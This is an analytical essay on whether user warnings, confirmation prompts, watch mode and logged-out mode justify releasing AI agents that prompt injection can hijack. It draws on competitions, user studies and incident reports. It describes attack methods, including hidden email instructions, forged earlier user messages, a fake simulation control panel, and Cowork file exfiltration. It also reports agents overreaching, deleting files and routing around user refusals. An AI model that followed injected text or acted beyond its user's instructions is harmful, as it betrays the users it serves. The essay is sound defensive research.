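# Do user warnings and confirmation prompts make it responsible to release AI agents that can be hijacked?

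## What vendors ask users to do, and why

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser, an email account, files or a command line. When a user asks for a result, the agent reads a page, clicks or types something, reads what comes back, and uses that to choose its next step. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all offer such agents, and some can act inside the user's signed-in accounts.

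All that reading exposes agents to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. An agent is hijacked when it follows those instructions instead of its user's. None of the three companies claims to have fixed this vulnerability, but they release agents anyway and rely on users for part of the defence.

### How an email hijacks an agent

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with fairly low stakes. A user asks an agent to check the inbox for urgent messages, and the agent's email tool returns the text of recent mail. One message, which looks like marketing, comes from an attacker and instructs the agent to mark another message, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The model now has the user's request and the attacker's instruction in one body of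 text, with nothing that reliably separates them. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it marks the deadline message as read and summarises everything else. The user gets an answer that looks complete, and the attacker never needed the user's password.

A hijacked agent can cause harm far out of proportion to the task it was given. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own testing system found against Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The system planted an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the resignation letter. The agent could do this because it had access to the user's email, and what an attacker can do depends on such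 access and hardly at all on what the user asked for.

### Why the flaw remains

Training has made agents harder to hijack, but none is immune. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

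Participants could see the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, so these rates are an upper bound for this type of attack and a poor measure of how often it happens to real users. Still, a low success rate per attempt offers limited reassurance, because attackers can keep trying. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 amounts to about sixty successes in roughly 12,000 attempts, across 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes also kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

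Newer models have replaced the ones in that competition, but the improvement seems uneven. TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) that failure rates were low when attacks came directly through chat and higher when they came through tools and outside content, which are the main worry for an agent.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a further, theoretical reason to expect the problem to last. It describes a hypothetical email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command for a filter to catch. The request is fraudulent if the approval isn't real, but the text is the same either way.

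Their formal argument starts with two states of the world that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one, an action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has faked the circumstances that would make it appropriate. The agent must therefore take the action with the same probability *p* in both states. It carries out the attack with probability *p* in the second state and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p* in the first. These two error rates add up to 1, so training can shift *p* but cannot lower both rates at once.

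The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, as the paper acknowledges. It does not show that an agent will always face such a pair of states, because that depends on what the agent can verify. A cryptographic signature could show who sent a message, a company's records could show whether an approval exists, and the agent could ask the user. But each of these checks covers only some claims, and an attacker can invent new ones.

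Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write and refine emails to an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. With up to 45 tries per scenario, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails without the refinement. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. This is a good argument for consulting the user, who would immediately recognise the message as fake, provided that the confirmation prompt shows the forged message as well as the action it led to.

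OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 article that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Four measures and what they demand

Vendors' requests to users take four forms: warnings, confirmation prompts, watch mode and logged-out mode. Microsoft, for example, warns users about Windows 11 features that let an agent work in the background on their files. In November 2025 it advised people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", as Windows Central reported in *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. The later wording, in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), is a little softer and recommends reading the page and understanding those implications. One of them, according to Microsoft, is that malicious content in a document could lead an agent to leak data or install malware.

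A user who sees a warning has to understand a kind of attack that specialists still argue about, guess at their own exposure, and decide whether to accept the risk, all before any attack happens. The warning doesn't help when an attack arrives weeks later. On Windows, one administrator turns the setting on for every account on the computer, so other people in a household or office can run a risk they never read about.

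A confirmation prompt asks the user to allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's agents have used these prompts for steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Each time, the user has to compare the proposed action with what they intended and notice if it doesn't match.

OpenAI reported in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that its agent asked the user for confirmation before 91% of relevant actions, which it considered an underestimate, and before practically all financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions. Those tests dealt with the agent's ordinary mistakes. OpenAI had trained the model to ask, so the safeguard depended at least partly on the same model that an attacker tries to take over through prompt injection. The figures do not show how often a hijacked agent would ask, or how users respond when asked.

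OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains that watch mode alerts the user when a site is sensitive, requires the user to keep that tab active, and pauses the agent if the user moves away. The system card for the earlier ChatGPT agent also describes a pause when the user becomes inactive. OpenAI likened this to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. An active tab shows that somebody is probably there, but it does not show that they are following what the agent does.

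In logged-out mode, the agent browses without using existing cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to a website, and it enters an account only with the user's specific approval. OpenAI's stated reason, in *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, is that this reduces the risk of an attacker reaching the user's data or acting as the user.

This protection differs from the other three because, once the user has chosen it, it limits the damage even if nobody is paying attention. It does not stop every attack. An instruction planted in an apartment listing could still lead the agent to recommend the wrong apartment, but the agent could not then empty the user's mailbox. The agent is also less useful, because without accounts it cannot answer email, pay a bill or change a booking. OpenAI took this approach further in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, which turns off live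 browsing and agent mode, according to *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026).

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, explained how users should choose among these settings on 22 October 2025, the day after Atlas launched. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes his statement at length. Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He recommended logged-out mode whenever a task does not need the user's accounts, and signed-in use mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He wrote that adding ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than a request like "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed".

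That advice is sensible but hard to apply to email, because anyone can put text into a user's inbox, even if the user fully trusts the mail service.

### What the companies offer now

OpenAI has since withdrawn both products that had watch mode. Its *ChatGPT agent* help page now lists the agent as unavailable, and *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. In late November 2026, OpenAI's safety page *Understanding prompt injections* still listed logged-out mode in Atlas and watch mode in ChatGPT agent among the controls that protect users.

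One replacement is the cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it asks by default before visiting a new website, and it asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something. It keeps working after the user closes the computer and pauses when it needs the user, whereas watch mode stopped the agent when the user left.

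The cloud browser's short history also shows how strong the pull towards account access is. In July 2026 OpenAI restricted it to public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. By August it accepted logins, as the technology site Notebookcheck reported. In October OpenAI let ChatGPT operate the tabs open in a user's Chrome browser. Users are typically signed in there already, as Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*.

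Microsoft has moved more cautiously. Its support page, last updated in December 2025, says the Windows features are in preview, are off by default, and can be enabled only by an administrator. In newer preview builds, Windows asks for consent before an agent opens the user's personal folders, and the user can choose to always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it. Anthropic's Chrome side panel now approves actions automatically by default, with the Claude model screening them.

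### The case for releasing agents anyway

The vendors rely on their own safeguards as well as on users. OpenAI trains its models to ignore injected instructions, runs automated monitors that it can update quickly when a new attack appears, isolates some of the code that its agents run, and pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Microsoft gives each agent its own Windows account with limited permissions, according to the company's design description, *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025).

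Several imperfect layers can add up to a good defence. Suppose, for illustration, that a model ignores 95% of attacks, a monitor stops 90% of the rest, and the user catches half of what remains. One attack in 400 then gets through. That figure assumes the layers fail independently, but a patient attacker will look for a message that gets past all of them. This is why Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, regards 99% as a failing grade in security.

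The argument from choice is that adults may accept a known risk in exchange for a benefit. OpenAI says it explains the risks of connecting ChatGPT to other apps so users can make informed decisions, and Microsoft leaves its features off until somebody turns them on. People also use email despite phishing. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that it had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection on a significant scale.

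The best argument for confirmation prompts is that users know what they intended. A monitor can detect that an agent is about to send tax documents to an accountant, but it may be unable to tell whether the user wanted that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's result gives this argument some theoretical support, since asking the user can supply a missing fact that no amount of training would.

On the day Atlas launched, Willison (2025) wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to "carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". Stuckey's statement the next day answered part of this objection by listing the other layers of defence. Willison welcomed the detail, in particular OpenAI's ability to spot new attacks across its whole user base, but he still objected that leaving security decisions about signed-in use to the user was "an unfair burden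 to place on almost any user".

He also tried watch mode on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and on an online bank, and Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. This was one person's trial in the product's first days, so we can't tell from it whether the mode was faulty or just did not cover those sites. Either way, watch mode would not have protected a user who relied on it there.

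I think Willison is right about the burden, at least for signed-in use.

The appeal of an agent is that it does the work while the user does something else, and a safeguard that requires the user to watch the agent constantly removes most of that appeal.

### Four conditions

For these measures to justify releasing an agent that attackers can hijack, users would have to understand the risk they are accepting, including those who share a computer with the person who clicked the setting. They would also have to notice the attack. Most successful attacks in the competition left no trace in the agent's final reply, so users would usually have to read the agent's individual steps or spot something odd in a confirmation prompt.

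Users would also have to be able to stop the attack in time. A confirmation prompt lets them do this for the actions that trigger one, and watch mode lets them do it if they react quickly, but a warning does not. Finally, it would have to be fair to ask this of users, given their expertise, how often they would have to be alert, and what the vendor could have done instead.

Logged-out mode requires much less of users. They have to know when to choose it and accept that the agent can do less, but the agent can't access their accounts unless they approve a sign-in, even if they don't notice anything wrong.

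## Experiments on whether people catch dangerous actions

Researchers can test whether people notice an attack and stop it in time by showing them dangerous actions and counting how many they block. In August 2026 Anthropic published a large experiment of this kind on Claude Code, its coding agent. It compared automated review, in which a model decides whether to allow an action, with people answering confirmation prompts, who did very badly.

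### One dangerous command per session

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one confirmation prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because the experimenters changed only the prompt's text.

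The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Willison pointed out that automated review would still have let 11% through.

One might hope that people would catch what the model misses. Anthropic reported that automated review blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that automated review allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

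| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either human or automated review could veto a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Automated review alone stopped 89.0%, so human review would have added about 0.6 percentage points.

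Testers blocked only six (5.2%) of the 116 commands that automated review missed, compared with 14.6% of those it caught. If the testers and the automated review had failed independently, we would expect testers to have blocked about 16 of the 116. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both. The earlier illustration of layered defences assumed that a user would catch half of the attacks that got past the model and the monitor, which let one attack in 400 through. If the user catches only 5%, about one in 210 gets through.

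This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with automated review running alongside them. They might concentrate better if they saw fewer prompts, or they might pay less attention because something else was checking. Anthropic's experiment did not test human and automated review together.

Other reasons for caution are that Anthropic was testing its own product and that the testers had no code of their own to lose. The article also doesn't report how often automated review wrongly blocked harmless commands in these sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, only a very large bias could explain a gap of 75 points.

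Automated review also misses some harmful side effects that a person reading the same prompt would probably miss too. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which Claude Code's automated review allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database command also deleted three tables. Neither side effect was visible in the command, so the paper's method first runs commands in an isolated environment and evaluates them by their effects.

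### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to older research on automation. People tend to make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and they don't easily switch to slow, careful thinking in the middle of a task. They also tend to accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias), and to monitor a system less once it has proved reliable. A long run of harmless prompts encourages all of this, because approving is nearly always the right answer, takes one click,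 and lets the work continue.

But fatigue within the session explains only part of the result. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so capping the number of prompts would not have made them good reviewers. Some may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who did not, for instance by working faster and reading less. If so, the fall from 17% to 5% overstates the effect of fatigue.

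### Eighteen actions on an ordinary day

Most people who use an agent for email or shopping will never have to judge a computer command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated day on which an agent proposed 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven were part of the assigned task, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The overreach included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

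The 34 people who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. Their block rate was much better than 13.6%, but they still approved about 40% of the overreach. Approving it was not always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

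Another 35 people first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. After adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided every action individually (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar in the original randomised sample.

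The rules failed mostly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that reached them as confirmation prompts. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts that Yan could match to their own earlier answer of "never". They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but an attacker would benefit from the same willingness to do so. Participants reported feeling highly in control throughout.

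In Yan's remaining group, labelled AUTO, a model reviewed actions but could not block them. It allowed eight actions and referred the ten it classed as uncertain to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The 44 participants knew that uncertain actions would be referred to them, but they still approved 46% of the overreach. They blocked slightly less overreach than the people who decided on every action, despite seeing far fewer prompts. AUTO therefore shows how people respond when a model refers uncertain actions to them, whereas Anthropic's experiment measured a model that made the decision itself.

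If the model had blocked every action it classified as doubtful, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also three that the user needed, including the $35 ride to the airport. People, by contrast, were good at letting wanted actions through, which supports the argument that users know what they intended.

### Why the two results differ

No experiment has tested the differences between these studies one at a time, so any explanation of the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is inference.

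How often bad actions occur probably has a large effect on whether people catch them. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session, while seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so attentive participants would soon have learned to expect more. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) gives some support to this idea. It reports on about 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. This is weak evidence about ordinary work, because the players had chosen to play a game about spotting threats and some did well partly by blocking nearly everything.

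The participants' tasks also differed. Anthropic's testers had coding tasks to finish, and the prompts interrupted them. Yan gave participants no other work, telling them that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant".

Plain language may also have helped, since "Read your private messages" is easier to judge than a line of code. However, players of Wauters's game did reasonably well with technical commands, which suggests that wording was not the main obstacle for people with the right background.

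Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, so they had little time to tire. But Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous actions even early in their sessions, so session length probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies.

Real prompt injections are usually rare and arrive unannounced in the middle of other work. Anthropic's experiment matches those conditions more closely, so a catch rate nearer 13.6% seems the safer assumption for an agent that prompts often. People might take more care with their own money and files than with a vendor's test environment, and so catch more attacks. They would catch fewer if the attacker made the action look ordinary, since the command in the experiment was clearly dangerous.

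### When the agent really is hijacked

Neither of these studies exposed people to a live prompt injection. Anthropic's experimenters wrote the dangerous prompt themselves, and Yan's simulated agent overreached without any attacker. Anthropic also commissioned a test without human participants from the company Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review switched on. Without the review, these attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models, so the test could show little about what the review added.

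In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to complete three tasks each with agents that the researchers had compromised. Five of the nine scenarios used prompt injection. In one, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's ranking of job candidates. The other four tampered with the agent's memory or tools. Each participant had one of three protections: a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious.

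Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes. Even so, only 8.6% of the disclaimer group counted as noticing something, compared with 20% of the reminder group and 25% of the alert group. In the disclaimer group, 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the ranking of the protections is more reliable than the exact differences between them.

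The disclaimer is the most similar of these to a vendor's warning, and only 24% of the people who were supposed to see it noticed it. This weakens the idea that users knowingly accept the risk.

The interrupting alert worked much better where people could check the output easily. On a web search task, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert. On an email task, where the agent leaked information and deleted the evidence, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the alerts, because they took them as a sign of a careful system.

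### Better confirmation prompts

These results could just mean that current prompts are badly designed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with attacks that an ordinary prompt would hide. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note hidden in a vendor's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw invoices.

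Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious actions, for 960 decisions in total. Each person used one of four interfaces:

| What the prompt showed | Malicious actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
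| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last interface put the user's restriction at the top and showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The user had to decide whether this was allowed.

Better prompts do seem to help, and most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information around the consequence helps further. After adjustment, this design did 7.9 points better than the plain log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, a wide range as expected with 20 people per interface.

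With the best interface, people still approved almost a quarter of the malicious actions, in a test where half of the requests were malicious. Each decision took about twice as long as with the short description, so reviewing 50 prompts would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. Nobody in this study made more than 12 decisions, so we don't know whether the improvement would last over 50 prompts. It seems more likely to last if the agent asks rarely.

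A good prompt of this kind also needs software that can trace where the file came from. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor without people, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Letting it block actions reduced the unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. The two tests used different cases, so the 5.0% and the 24.2% are not directly comparable. A monitor that can assemble the evidence for a good prompt can often stop the action itself, so the vendor could save prompts for cases where the user's intention is unclear.

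Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a clearer display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools are necessary but not enough. They recommend giving reviewers breaks, rotating them, and planting known errors to see whether they catch them. A company could do this, but someone booking a holiday at home has no other reviewer to take a turn.

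### Watching an agent work

Watch mode requires continuous attention instead of a decision at each prompt. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of it. The study used Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that could control a browser. The researchers built websites with 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box or a hidden condition. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on eight others. They watched recordings of the agent and could pause them, or skip a task to show that they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

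The paper's text reports that people avoided more manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when overseeing the agent, but its table shows that they did better on 10, the same on four and worse on two. For example, the share who avoided a bad default setting rose from 33% to 80%, while the share who avoided a forced registration fell from 40% to 25%. These results are moderately encouraging for human oversight. However, the study compared people overseeing the agent with people working alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the agent itself, Operator, which the researchers picked because it was the best of six at avoiding these tricks.

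People often succeeded by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, without working out what was wrong with the page. That could work against prompt injection too, provided the hijacked agent does something visibly odd. Watching the agent narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the item it had selected or the tab it had opened. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing steps because the screen changed so quickly. Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it.

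These participants were assigned to oversee the agent, whereas a user at home would probably have something else to do. The instruction that hijacks an agent may also be in a part of the page that neither the agent's plan nor its clicks draw attention to.

Vendors also cannot easily tell whether someone is supervising properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements, typing and heart rates of 36 people as they used a coding agent on six tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. When they missed one, they were still confident in the result 79% of the time.

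This experiment tested how people check finished work, which differs from approving an action or watching it happen, though its eye-tracking results are still relevant to watch mode. People who caught a defect moved their eyes differently on average from people who missed one, but this difference did not hold up when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures. Time was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. An active browser tab reveals less about attention than gaze-tracking glasses do, so if the glasses cannot reliably show whether someone is checking the work, the tab can't either.

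## What records and incidents from products in use show

Records from ordinary use avoid the artificial conditions of those experiments, but nobody knows how many of the actions users approved were dangerous.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of confirmation prompts. In August it reported a figure of 97% and took this as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

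The approval rate is poor evidence for that, though it may well be true. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so a careful user would approve most of it too. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The approval rates of a user who catches every dangerous prompt and a user who catches none would differ by only 0.1 percentage points. Users also reject prompts because they disagree with the agent about how to do the job, and those rejections would hide such a small difference. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, since either better models or less attentive users could have caused it.

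Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, since rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different approach. But they show that users of the same product do push back when they have views about the question, which is a reason to ask them less often and about larger decisions.

Having the user approve an agent's plan would not do much against prompt injection by itself. The agent often encounters the injected instructions in a page or file that it opens after the approval, so the plan looks fine when the user sees it. Approval helps only if something later prevents the agent from departing from the plan.

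Many users had turned off some or all permission prompts, and improving a prompt does not help when it is turned off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had either used that setting at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grew with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

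### What developers report about themselves

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Sixty-four per cent often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Careful code review is not much of a substitute for reviewing actions, because a command that reads a password file may leave no trace in the finished code.

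Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. Heavy users presumably hear more of these stories and face more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey like this can't show that knowledge makes anyone careless, but the result makes it harder to believe that a warning, which can only add to what people know, will change what they approve.

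*Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) helps explain the behaviour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described skipping review entirely with three hours left before a deadline.

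A third interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while Codex stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. Agents look for alternatives by design, which is usually helpful. But when a user denies one action by a hijacked agent, the agent can still pursue the attacker's goal in another way.

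People tend to overstate how much attention they pay. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain it aloud, said they understood it only partly or not at all. Both research teams also recruited volunteers, partly through social media and professional contacts, and people with strong opinions about agents may have been more likely to respond. Interviews are a good way to learn why people stop reading prompts, but they can't provide a reliable estimate of how many people stop or how much they are harmed as a result.

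### Reports of lost and leaked files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anybody. Most reports had more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168, the software around it (including filters and permission rules) in 218, and user review in 105.

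In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, so user review in this collection typically failed because no prompt appeared. This fits Anthropic's figures on sessions with the checks off. Zhong and colleagues say people choose that setting because there are too many prompts. In 31 reports, a confirmation prompt appeared but did not reveal what the action would do. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

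Prompt injection contributed to only 21 reports, but this is weak evidence that agents' honest mistakes are the bigger danger, because reports depend on someone noticing the harm. Users will usually notice and complain when their files disappear, but they may never find out that an agent has copied their password. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the affected user was aware, 8% involved a user who remained unaware, and those cases came from security researchers.

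The collection also leaves out all the sessions in which nothing went wrong and all the attacks that a user stopped at the prompt, so the 105 reports can't be used to estimate how often user review fails. They show that the failures seen in experiments also happen to people with real files, and that the damage can be lasting. Where a report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

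Zhong and colleagues propose making more of an agent's actions reversible. Their experimental file system holds all changes aside until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Users would review what the agent actually did once, at the end, instead of being interrupted many times. Rejecting changes can't undo theft, such as a leaked password, so the system still has to ask before an agent reads sensitive files.

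### Cowork's first week

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that brings Claude Code's abilities to people who don't program. The user connects a folder, and Claude can read, edit and create files in it. Anthropic mentioned prompt injection in its announcement, and on its help page it advised users to keep sensitive files away from the agent, limit it to trusted sites, and "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

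In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) liked the product and thought Anthropic was being honest about the risk. But he objected to the last piece of advice because he did not think it "fair to tell regular non-programmer users to watch out" for such signs.

Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated how an attacker could steal a user's files through Cowork. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and adds a document from elsewhere that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for an analysis, the agent sends one of the confidential files to the attacker's account. Cowork never asks for approval. The user could find the command by expanding an entry in the activity display, but would then have to understand it.

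This was a staged attack with no real victim, and the main version used one of Anthropic's weaker models, but in a separate test PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records. Another researcher, Johann Rehberger, had reported the underlying weakness before Cowork existed, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

Anthropic's advice would hardly have helped this user, who saw no confirmation prompt to refuse and little sign of the attack. Keeping confidential files out of the folder would have prevented the theft, but the user had asked the agent to analyse those files.

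Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic at first emphasised the user's responsibility to monitor the agent. The company then confirmed that it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated environment where the agent runs its code. The update would limit the agent's access to sensitive files and change how it interacted with the service that the attack had used.

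Anthropic's current guidance, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, still tells users to monitor for suspicious actions. It adds that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should look for patterns instead, such as the agent opening files or websites they never mentioned. This advice is more realistic, but it probably would not have exposed the January attack, in which the agent took a file from the folder it was supposed to be working on and sent it to a destination that Cowork's software trusted. Cowork also always asks before permanently deleting a file, but copying a file to an attacker does not trigger that prompt.

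The more useful advice on the page is for users to give Claude a dedicated folder, keep backups, and switch to manual approval for sensitive accounts or actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic also warns that a hijacked agent could act before the user notices, and that scheduled tasks run while nobody is watching.

### Blame without control

The same page tells users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. Whatever its legal force, this is the sort of arrangement for which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person who had little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company that built it.

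In Cowork's case, the charge is that by telling users to monitor the agent, Anthropic treats a flaw it already knew about as a user's failure to notice something. PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had put the risk on users by telling them to avoid sensitive files while encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops.

A serious reply is that users choose what the agent can reach. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) notes that Anthropic lets them decide which folders and connectors (links to other services) Claude can see. Only the user knows which folder holds the tax returns, and a person who connects the whole disk after reading a clear warning has made an informed choice. Some informed people do set limits. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 59% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other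 personal information. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* goes too far in arguing that ordinary people have no way to defend themselves, because they can protect files from a hijacked agent by never giving it access to them.

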